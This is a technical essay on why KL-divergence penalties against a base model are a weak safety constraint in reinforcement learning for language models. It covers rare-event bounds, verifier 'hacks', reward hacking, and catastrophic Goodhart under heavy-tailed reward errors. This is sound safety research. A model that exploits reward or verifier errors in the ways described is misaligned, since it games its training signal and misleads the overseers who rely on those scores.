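# Limits of KL divergence from a base model as a safety constraint

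## What a KL penalty is and what it is meant to prevent

Developers commonly finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring system rates each one, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The scores always contain errors, and intensive training tends to find responses that score well because of them. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training and a fixed earlier version of it. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the score, so the model loses some reward whenever it departs from its earlier behavior. Researchers adopted the penalty mainly to limit exploitation of scoring errors. Some have also looked to it to ensure that the trained model avoids whatever the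 starting model would almost never do. Later mathematical results and experiments have found limits to both uses.

### The training pipeline and the reference policy

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, and most later work uses variations of the same steps. OpenAI started with GPT-3 as the base model and hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers. Training on these demonstrations produced a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate network, the reward model,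 to give any response to a prompt a numerical score. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the SFT model generated a response to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the SFT model's weights.

The model in this last stage is the policy, π. Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward, U. This equals the true utility V, which is how good the response is by the standard the designers intended, plus a reward error X that nobody observes during training. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, an automated check such as an answer key or a test suite, and keep the rest of the setup much the same.

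A KL penalty measures divergence from a reference policy, and papers differ on which model they use for it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the pretrained model itself in its summarization experiments and a version with extra training on books in its style experiments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the SFT model, as the InstructGPT developers later did, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, still gives that as the usual choice. Even a model called "base" may already have been fine-tuned. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses "the initial base model" as its reference throughout, but one of its starting points is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training. The choice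 of reference matters for safety arguments because a base model may give some probability to villainous speech, and fine-tuning on demonstrations may have lowered that probability in the SFT model by an amount nobody measured.

Some recent methods update the reference model during training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) resets it to the current policy every set number of steps, and *ARMOR* (2026) resets it to the best model so far. The penalty then discourages large changes between resets but doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model, so it helps keep training stable but is a poor safety constraint. Other developers drop the KL term altogether, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several works that report better performance without it.

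### The direction of the divergence

For a prompt x and responses y, the penalty uses

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

One can estimate the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model by sampling responses from the policy, taking the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for each response to the reference model's, and averaging. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the two distributions generally gives a different value. Machine learning papers call the version described here "reverse" KL and the swapped version "forward" KL.

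The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own outputs, and this determines most of its behavior. If a policy always produces a response that the reference gives a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If the reference gave that response no chance at all, the divergence would be infinite. Dropping a common response has a much smaller effect. Suppose the reference asks a clarifying question 90% of the time, and the policy never asks one but keeps its other responses in the same proportions. The policy never samples the dropped responses, so they contribute exactly zero to the sum, whatever probability the reference gave them. *TMPO* (2026) states this formally. The divergence comes entirely from the remaining responses, which are each ten times more likely than before, and it equals ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Forward KL would be infinite in this case because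 it averages over the reference's outputs instead.

A policy can abandon most of what the reference does, including its good habits, while incurring only a modest KL penalty. *ARMOR* tracked forward and reverse KL during training and found that, under a reverse KL penalty, the policy collapsed onto a narrow set of shortcuts already present in the reference, and performance fell while forward KL climbed. Stiennon and colleagues, however, credit the penalty with deterring collapse to a single mode. The two claims are compatible because the penalty depends on how likely the collapsed behavior is under the reference. A single exact text has a minute probability under the reference, so always producing it adds many nats of KL, while always showing a habit that the reference shows one time in ten adds only 2.3.

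### The optimum under a penalty

With a penalty of strength β, training seeks the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Multiply each reference probability by exp(U/β), and let Z be the sum of the results over all responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

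$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{U(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Now write U as β log exp(U/β) and move it inside the logarithm of the KL term. The objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term log Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when its two arguments are equal, so the best policy is π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof. The operation is called exponential tilting. Z must be finite for it to work, and Z is not finite if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

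An example with invented numbers shows what β does. The reference model has three possible responses to a question. The reward model scores two of them correctly and badly overrates the third, which is confident nonsense with a true value of zero.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward U | True utility V | Optimum at β = 2 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correct answer | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.559 | 0.021 |
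| Thorough correct answer | 0.29 | 2 | 2 | 0.382 | 0.066 |
| Confident nonsense | 0.01 | 5 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.913 |

At β = 2 the multipliers exp(U/β) are 1.65, 2.72 and 12.2. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.154, 0.788 and 0.122, and dividing these by their sum, 2.064, gives the fifth column. The KL divergence is 0.08 nats. Average proxy reward rises from 1.33 to 1.62 and average true utility rises slightly, from 1.28 to 1.32, even though the nonsense becomes six times as common. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are 7.39, 54.6 and about 22,000. The divergence grows to 3.95 nats, average proxy reward rises to 4.72, and average true utility drops to 0.15.

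The reference model made the nonsense 29 times less likely than the thorough answer. A three-point lead in reward multiplies the nonsense's relative probability by about 4.5 at β = 2 and about 400 at β = 0.5. Reference probability enters the formula as a factor and reward enters through an exponent, so the penalty weakens quickly as β falls. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that responses with zero reference probability stay out of reach. This is the only absolute protection, and it has little practical use because a language model's output layer ordinarily gives every token some probability above zero.

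Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as a Bayesian update. The reference is the prior, exp(U/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. In their clearest example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the optimum is then exactly the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Reinforcement learning approximates this posterior by adjusting the network's weights, a procedure called variational inference. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that the penalty would be useful even with a flawless reward, because it prevents this collapse. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view does not yet explain some regularities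 of real training runs, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of KL divergence.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes up this reading for alignment, and I think rightly treats the prior as part of the safety question.

 

When KL-penalized training is viewed as Bayesian inference, the pretrained model is the prior and the reward is evidence. A strong penalty allows only a modest update from the prior, while with a weak one the reward counts as nearly conclusive evidence. Whatever the penalty's strength, the posterior only reweights outputs to which the prior already gave nonzero probability.

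### Penalties, budgets and the length of a response

A KL penalty subtracts a fixed amount, β, from the objective for each nat of divergence from the base model, while a KL budget limits the total divergence. For a well-behaved reward, they lead to the same family of policies. In the example, the optimum at β = 0.5 is also the best policy available under a budget of 3.95 nats. They differ when the reward is badly wrong, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite divergence, whereas a budget limits divergence however large the reward is.

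Ziegler and colleagues fixed the penalty coefficient β at 0.1 or 0.03 for summarization. In other experiments, runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so they adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per update, to steer toward a target of 6, 8 or 10 nats. A cruder option is to stop training when the divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that, compared with early stopping, explicit penalties often extract more proxy reward at a given divergence but no more true reward.

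Any KL figure in nats also needs to be given with the response length. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the token log ratios, and the KL divergence of the whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and 500 over 50,000. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets for continuations of 24 tokens. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), typical implementations give the reward once, at the end of the response, but apply the penalty at each token.

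The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. Programs can't sum over all possible responses, so they estimate the divergence from samples. Shah and colleagues show that adding the sampled log ratio to the reward gives the correct gradient on average, while adding it directly to the training loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, which adds noise but no penalty. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, puts a different estimator in the loss, and they conclude that GRPO does not optimize the intended objective. Real training may therefore not reach the tilted optimum that the theorems describe.

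### The hope that the reward is accurate near the reference policy

A reward model learns from human judgments of particular responses, often sampled from the reference policy or something close to it, so its scores can be trusted mainly for similar text. Ziegler and colleagues say that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward is valid. Stiennon and colleagues and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) give the same reason.

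Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the idea into a definition that also covers hand-written rewards. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. In a traffic simulator with a few autonomous cars among human drivers, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as all the cars drive roughly as people do. Because the correlation is an average under the base policy, the proxy and the true reward can disagree by any amount in situations that policy rarely or never reaches, and a different policy might reach them.

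Stiennon and colleagues directly tested whether staying close to the base model keeps a reward model reliable. They trained summarizers against one reward model at a range of penalty strengths and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, human preference fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became negatively correlated. This fits the idea that the reward model becomes less reliable with distance from the base model, but it can't show that a short distance is safe for every reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows mathematically that this stronger claim fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Laidlaw and colleagues still rely on staying close to the base model, but they measure distance differently.

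### The hope that rare behavior stays rare

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason for the penalty, which is to discourage the policy from taking actions the reference would almost never take. If the policy often takes such an action, the log ratio is large and so is the divergence, even where other measures of distance barely change. Very bad outcomes that are very unlikely under the reference should therefore remain very unlikely under the policy.

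This argument requires the reference policy to make catastrophic behavior rare, and the divergence to be small compared with that rarity. It doesn't require the reward to be accurate anywhere. Even if the proxy gave a catastrophic action a very high reward, a tight enough budget would keep that action rare. Simple arithmetic shows how small the divergence must be, but the condition on the reference is harder to check, because the reference is itself a trained network, and the people whose conduct its developers trust are only the source of its data. Cohen and colleagues prove that closeness to a predictor of trustworthy people does not ensure closeness to the people. Experiments on harmful characters in pretraining text, and on fine-tuning that brings them out, test how much probability the reference policy already gave to behavior that its developers assumed was negligible.

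## How much a small KL divergence can change the probability of a rare behavior

An inequality from information theory gives the minimum KL divergence needed to raise the probability of a behavior from p under the reference to q under the policy. It applies to any behavior that can be recognized in a response, such as containing working malware. The resulting limit on q is so weak that if p is one in a million, 0.08 nats is enough to raise q to one in a hundred.

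### Deriving the bound

Sort all responses into two groups, those that show the behavior and those that don't, and keep only the group label. Throwing away detail in this way can't increase the KL divergence, because someone who sees only the label has no more evidence about which model wrote the response than someone who sees the whole text. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality. With two groups left, the divergence is the one between two biased coins, so

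$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, get from here to a simpler form in a few lines. Splitting the logarithms turns the left side into

$$q\ln\frac{1}{p} + \big[q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)\big] + (1-q)\ln\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

The bracket is lowest at q = 1/2, where it equals −ln 2, and the last term is never negative. Replacing the bracket with −ln 2 and dropping the last term gives

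$$q \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

The behavior's rarity in the reference appears only inside a logarithm, so if developers made the behavior a thousand times rarer there, the denominator would grow by only 6.9. The next table uses the exact inequality to give the smallest divergence, in nats, at which a policy can show a behavior with probability q.

| Probability under the policy | Reference: 1 in 1,000 | Reference: 1 in a million | Reference: 1 in a billion |
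|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.082 | 0.151 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

To check one entry, take a behavior whose probability goes from one in a million to 1%. The log ratio for responses that show the behavior is ln 10,000, or 9.21. These are 1% of the policy's responses, so they contribute 0.092 to the average. The other 99% have each become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.010. The KL divergence is therefore 0.082 nats for a ten-thousandfold increase in the behavior's probability.

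Extreme rarity under the reference does surprisingly little to limit a behavior's probability under the policy. Suppose a behavior has probability e^-1000 under the reference, or about one in 10^434, which is far too rare to find by sampling. With a budget of 10 nats, the simple form allows the policy a probability of 10.69/1,000, or 1.07%, and the exact inequality allows 1.01%, which is about once in every hundred responses.

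### The bound is attainable

A policy reaches the limit exactly if it multiplies the probability of every response that shows the behavior by q/p and the probability of every other response by (1−q)/(1−p). *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) generalizes this result. Among all policies whose average reward reaches a given level, the one with the least KL divergence from the reference policy is an exponentially tilted version of the reference. If the reward is 1 for the behavior and 0 otherwise, the tilt is exactly this rescaling. KL-penalized training therefore pushes the policy toward producing whatever the reward favors with as little KL divergence as possible.

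The same formula gives the size of scoring error needed to make a rare behavior common. Suppose every response with the behavior scores Δ points more than every response without it. Tilting then multiplies the behavior's odds by exp(Δ/β), so raising its probability from one in a million to one half requires Δ = 13.8β. Ziegler and colleagues used two settings for summarization, β = 0.1 and β = 0.03, for which the required Δ is 1.4 and 0.41 points.

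A policy with 6 nats of divergence has not necessarily made any one-in-a-million behavior common. The divergence can come from changes in tone, length, formatting and the correctness of answers. A harmful behavior becomes common only if the reward favors it or if it accompanies something the reward favors. The inequality limits how common a behavior could be at a given KL divergence when nobody knows which changes produced that divergence.

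### Averages over prompts and tokens

Training reports usually give KL divergence as a mean over many prompts. Suppose a policy matches its reference on all but one prompt in 10,000, and on that prompt it always gives a response that the reference would give one time in a million. The divergence on that prompt is 13.8 nats, but it adds only 0.0014 nats to the mean. Random variation between batches could easily hide a change of that size.

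Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that the rare-event bound also holds for averages, so mean KL and the mean reference probability limit the policy's mean probability. In the example, the policy's mean probability is about one in 10,000. Concentrating the behavior on one prompt gives a mean KL roughly four times as high as spreading it evenly over all prompts, which would give only 0.00036 nats. But both values are tiny, and the guarantee concerns a prompt drawn at random. A user who sends the affected prompt gets the bad response every time. In a deployment with a billion queries that resemble the training prompts, this would happen about 100,000 times. Someone who discovers the prompt can send it as often as they like, and we can't infer from the training average how often that will be.

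Averaging over tokens has a similar effect. A budget of 20 nats is enough to make certain something that the reference does once in 485 million episodes, but over a 256-token episode it averages less than 0.08 nats per token, which sounds like close imitation. Cohen and colleagues set this budget in an experiment with a simulated teacher and student, and the policy used much of it early on to switch to a simple pattern that added little divergence as it continued. They advise practitioners to consider total divergence instead of divergence per token. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) also distinguishes the two quantities, in training that keeps answers stable when a prompt is reworded. In that setting, the divergence divided by length is only a surrogate for the full divergence, and even the undivided sum is exact only if the policy itself generates the partial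 responses, instead of taking them from pre-written text.

There is good evidence that real training concentrates its changes on few tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems. They took the trained models' own solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and measured how much each trained model's predictions differed from the original's at every token. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that can't exceed ln 2. DAPO was trained without a KL penalty, yet its predictions were almost identical to the original's at more than 83% of positions. The figure was over 98% for SimpleRL, which was trained under tighter constraints. The differences were largest on average near the start of a response, where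 a model chooses its approach, and rose again slightly at the end.

The team then tested whether those few positions mattered. They had the original model write solutions but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's, and accuracy rose progressively toward the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions brought accuracy back down to the original level. This change improved mathematical performance, but a harmful change that also depended on a few early tokens would leave the mean per-token KL divergence just as low. Supervised fine-tuning produced much denser changes, so not all fine-tuning is this sparse.

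### Best-of-n sampling as a comparison

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference, scores them and keeps the one with the highest reward. It involves no training, but it changes the distribution of responses, and many papers have given the resulting KL divergence from the reference as exactly ln n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is only an upper bound, both for a single prompt and for an average over prompts. In their counterexample, the reference gives two equally likely answers and the reward prefers one. As n grows, best-of-n almost always picks the preferred answer, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula increases without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so unlikely that n draws would almost never repeat one,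 as with long texts.

By this formula, best-of-16 has a divergence of at most 1.8 nats, and best-of-1,000 at most 5.9. The bound reaches 10 nats at about 60,000 samples, so a policy with a divergence of 10 nats has moved about as far from the base model, by this measure, as one that generates 60,000 answers to every prompt and returns the best.

Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference can produce a rare behavior at very different rates. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to a behavior that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference. Best-of-1,000 sampling returns the behavior whenever it appears among the 1,000 draws, which happens about 0.1% of the time. A trained policy with the same KL of 5.9 nats could produce it 48% of the time. Best-of-n can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of n, but a limit on average KL doesn't cap the density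 ratio in this way.

Best-of-n can also make low-ranked responses far less likely without a large KL divergence. With n = 1,000, a response from the bottom half of the reward ranking wins only if all thousand draws come from the bottom half, which has probability 2^-1000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n for the forward divergence, which reflects these drops in probability. For n = 1,000 that is 992 nats, compared with 5.9 for the divergence that a KL penalty uses. If a reward model undervalues a cautious kind of answer, best-of-1,000 can nearly eliminate it at a KL that many developers would consider moderate.

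### What a KL limit does guarantee

Cohen and colleagues defend KL because behavior that is impossible under the reference stays impossible at any finite divergence. They compare it with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of responses. Giving a 1% chance to something the reference never does makes the KL divergence infinite but can add as little as 0.01 to the total variation distance. They prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-optimal actions become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the people its developers trust. When the reward is wrong, these may be the actions to avoid, so KL is the better choice of the two.

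For behaviors that are possible, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in either direction:

$$|q-p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any behavior, good or bad, to at most the square root of KL/2. At 0.02 nats, no probability can change by more than 10 percentage points, so if the base model asks a clarifying question 90% of the time, the policy must ask one at least 80% of the time. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the change. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) also gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which replaces the bound with the square root of 1 − exp(−KL). This stays below 1 for any finite KL, but at 10 nats it allows a change of 99.998 percentage points.

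Pinsker's inequality also ignores how rare a behavior was to begin with, which makes it loose in the cases that matter most for safety. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats it as a relaxation of the exact two-group inequality and recommends a refined version for small probabilities. In the form that Gerchinovitz and colleagues give, the refined version is

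$$q \;\le\; p + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\max\{\ln(1/p),\,2\}}}.$$

For a behavior with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model and a divergence of 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.1% on the behavior's new probability. The simple rare-event bound gives 5.1%, the refined version gives 2.7%, and solving the exact inequality numerically gives 0.16%. The simple bound is loose here because its ln 2 term is much larger than the divergence, so it is useful mainly for divergences of a nat or more.

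Developers can also use the exact inequality to calculate how small the KL divergence must be to guarantee a safety target. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a deployed model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk. Suppose the reference fails once in a billion responses and developers want to guarantee that the policy fails less than once in a million. A KL limit guarantees this only if it is below about 0.000006 nats. The targets of 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set are more than a million times larger. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy within 0.000006 nats of its reference can't change the probability of any behavior by more than 0.17 percentage points, so a limit this small would also prevent most of the improvements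 developers train for.

### The reference's own rate and the direction of change

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out what a KL penalty guarantees in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their verifier gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to those it rejects. If training follows the exact gradient and starts at the reference, the penalized objective never falls. Since the reward also can't exceed 1, the divergence can't exceed (1 − a)/β, where a is the share of responses that the verifier accepted at the start and β is the weight on the KL penalty. They then use Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in the probability of a hack, which they define as an incorrect response that the verifier accepts.

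With a starting acceptance rate of 40% and β = 0.1, the divergence could reach 6 nats. At that divergence, Pinsker's inequality places no limit on how much a behavior's probability can change. It gives a limit only if β is above 0.3. The rare-event bound is a little tighter, but it still allows the probability of a hack to rise from one in a million under the reference model to 48%.

Moya and colleagues conclude that the probability of hacking is guaranteed to be low only when the reference's own hacking probability and the bound on KL are both small. If the reference hacks in 20% of its responses, a policy with zero divergence from it does too. A KL penalty also limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, so within the limit hacks may become more common and correct answers less common. To support this, they compare two worlds with the same verifier, where the accepted responses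 that are correct in one are the hacks in the other. The rewards, the reference and the penalty are identical in both worlds, so training is too, and any update that makes hacks rarer in the first makes correct answers rarer in the second. A KL penalty may still work well on a particular task, but it can't guarantee an improvement in both worlds. Better guarantees require outside information about which accepted responses are correct, such as an audit of some of them.

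KL divergence also doesn't measure how harmful a change is. It depends only on the two models' probabilities, so raising a behavior's probability from one in a million to certainty produces the same 13.8 nats whether the behavior is ending answers with a line of verse or inserting security holes into code. A harmless change of style may produce a high KL divergence, and the divergence may be low even when the model has changed dangerously on a few prompts.

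The penalty also does little to remove harmful behavior that the reference model already shows occasionally. Keeping such behavior adds nothing to the KL divergence, and if it is rare it hardly affects the average reward. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small model, DistilGPT2, on a single prompt with two-token completions, which let them calculate the total probability of offensive output exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then made little further progress, because the model had almost stopped producing the outputs that training needed to penalize. They then trained a second model to search for low-scoring outputs and lowered the probability of those it found, which reduced offensive output much further at nearly the same average reward. When they added a KL penalty, their method still gave a better trade-off than the standard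 ones, which suggests that rare harms need a training signal aimed at them.

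## Heavy-tailed reward errors and high proxy reward at almost no KL cost

A policy can raise a response's frequency from one in a million to one in a hundred at a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. This barely changes the average reward if the response has an ordinary score, but if it scores in the tens of thousands, it can account for nearly all of the average. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and true utility is light-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence, with true utility no better than the reference policy's.

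They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The result is milder than the name suggests, since true utility ends up where it began despite the optimization. A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post by the same group, explains the name by analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses an old skill completely but doesn't become much worse than chance at it.

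### How Theorem 1 works

Theorem 1 is about the distribution of rewards and doesn't involve a language model. Let Q be the distribution of the proxy reward U under the reference policy, shifted so that its average is zero, and let p(t) be the probability that a reward drawn from Q exceeds t. Q is heavy-tailed if exp(at)·p(t) goes to infinity as t grows, for every positive a. The theorem states that for any heavy-tailed Q with a finite average, any target M and any positive ε, there is a distribution P with an average above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

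The proof constructs P. Choose the gain you want, c, and a threshold t much larger than c. Then raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, and scale down the probability of all other rewards to make room. Within each of the two groups, relative probabilities stay as they were. The average reward rises by

$$\left(\frac{c}{t}-p(t)\right)\Big(\mathbb{E}_Q[U\mid U>t]-\mathbb{E}_Q[U\mid U\le t]\Big).$$

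The first factor is the probability moved from the lower group to the upper one, and the second is the difference between the two groups' average rewards. The upper group's average is more than t and the lower group's is less than zero, so the difference is more than t. The gain is therefore more than c − t·p(t). Since Q has a finite average, t·p(t) shrinks to zero as t grows, so the gain is at least c in the limit.

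The KL divergence has two terms because each group's probabilities changed by a single factor:

$$\left(1-\frac{c}{t}\right)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-p(t)}+\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{p(t)}.$$

As t grows, both 1 − c/t and 1 − p(t) approach 1, so the first term vanishes. The second term is at most (c/t)·ln(1/p(t)). Because the tail is heavy, for any positive a, p(t) is eventually larger than exp(−a·t), so ln(1/p(t)) is less than a·t and the second term is less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero.

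Doubling the threshold halves the share of extreme responses the policy needs, while the log of their rarity less than doubles. In the borderline case of an exponential tail, p(t) = exp(−t), the log of the rarity is exactly t, and the construction's divergence settles at c nats as the threshold rises.

### A worked example

Suppose the reward has a Pareto distribution where the chance of exceeding t is t^-3 for t above 1. The average reward is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75, so its spread looks ordinary by the usual measures. Here c = 10. The last column of the table shows the largest possible gain at the same KL divergence for a Gaussian reward with variance 1.

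| Threshold t | Share above t, reference | Share above t, policy | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) | Largest Gaussian gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.8 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10^15 | 0.01% | 15.0 | 0.0024 | 0.07 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10^21 | 0.0001% | 15.0 | 0.000034 | 0.008 |

We can check the second row using the average rewards, which are 1,500 for responses above 1,000 and about 1.5 for the rest. Moving 1% of the probability from the lower group to the upper adds 15 points. This exceeds the lower bound c, which is 10, because c was calculated as if rewards above the threshold averaged no more than the threshold itself. The extreme responses become ten million times more likely, a log ratio of 16.1, so at 1% of the output they contribute 0.161 nats to the KL divergence. The other 99% become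 slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.010 nats.

A higher c gives a larger gain. With c = 1,000 and a threshold of 100 million, the average reward rises by 1,500 points at a KL divergence of 0.0004 nats. The gain can also grow while the divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues plot a case with the same kind of tail in which the policy raises the share of extreme rewards to 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t. In the Pareto example, this raises the average reward by 150 points at a threshold of 10 billion, with a KL divergence of about half a millionth of a nat.

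For comparison, a 10-point gain requires at least 50 nats if the reward is Gaussian with unit variance, and at least 7.6 nats if it is exponential with mean 1.

The failure can also occur with lighter tails than the Pareto's. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, work with the Weibull family, where the chance of exceeding x is exp(−x^θ), and θ below 1 makes the distribution heavy-tailed. At θ = 1/2 the average, the variance and every higher moment are finite. Their example uses a procedure that draws n rewards and usually returns one at random, but returns the highest with a small probability proportional to 1/ln n. If that probability is 1/ln n and n is one million, the procedure returns the best draw 7% of the time, and the average reward is about 17, compared with 2 under the reference. At a trillion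 draws the average is about 31. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the information that the choice carries about the rewards limits the KL divergence to at most 0.74 nats at a million draws and 0.84 at a trillion. As n grows, the average reward increases without limit while the divergence stays below 1 nat.

### What happens to true utility

Theorem 1 shows that average proxy reward can rise while KL divergence stays near zero. Theorem 2 shows that light-tailed true utility can't rise along with it. When a quantity is light-tailed under the reference distribution, limiting KL divergence limits the quantity's average, which approaches its reference value as the divergence goes to zero.

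The rewritten objective that gave the tilted optimum also gives the bound. Put V in the place of U, and the objective can't exceed β log Z, so for every policy and every β at which the expectation is finite,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V]\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{V/\beta}\big].$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For a Gaussian V with mean 0 and variance 1, the second term is 1/(2β), and minimizing the total over β gives √(2·KL), the figure in the table's last column. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves a similar square-root bound for any reward whose tails are sub-Gaussian, meaning no heavier than a Gaussian's. For heavy-tailed quantities, the expectation on the right is infinite at every β, so the inequality gives no limit. Zhang and colleagues trace the failure of KL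 to this expectation, the moment generating function, being infinite. Kwa and colleagues prove Theorem 2 slightly differently, by observing that the highest average at a given divergence comes from an exponential tilt, which has a finite average when tails are light enough.

Corollary 1 combines the results to show that if V is light-tailed and reward errors make U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity and whose KL divergence goes to zero, while true utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. Suppose U has the Pareto distribution above and V is Gaussian with variance 1. At 0.0024 nats, average true utility can change by at most 0.07, but the proxy rises by 15, so at least 14.9 points of the increase are error.

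This argument holds however error and utility are related, because a tiny divergence leaves a light-tailed V almost unchanged even if the two are positively or negatively correlated. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post that preceded the paper, describes dropping the independence assumption, the weakest part of the group's earlier work, as one of its main advances.

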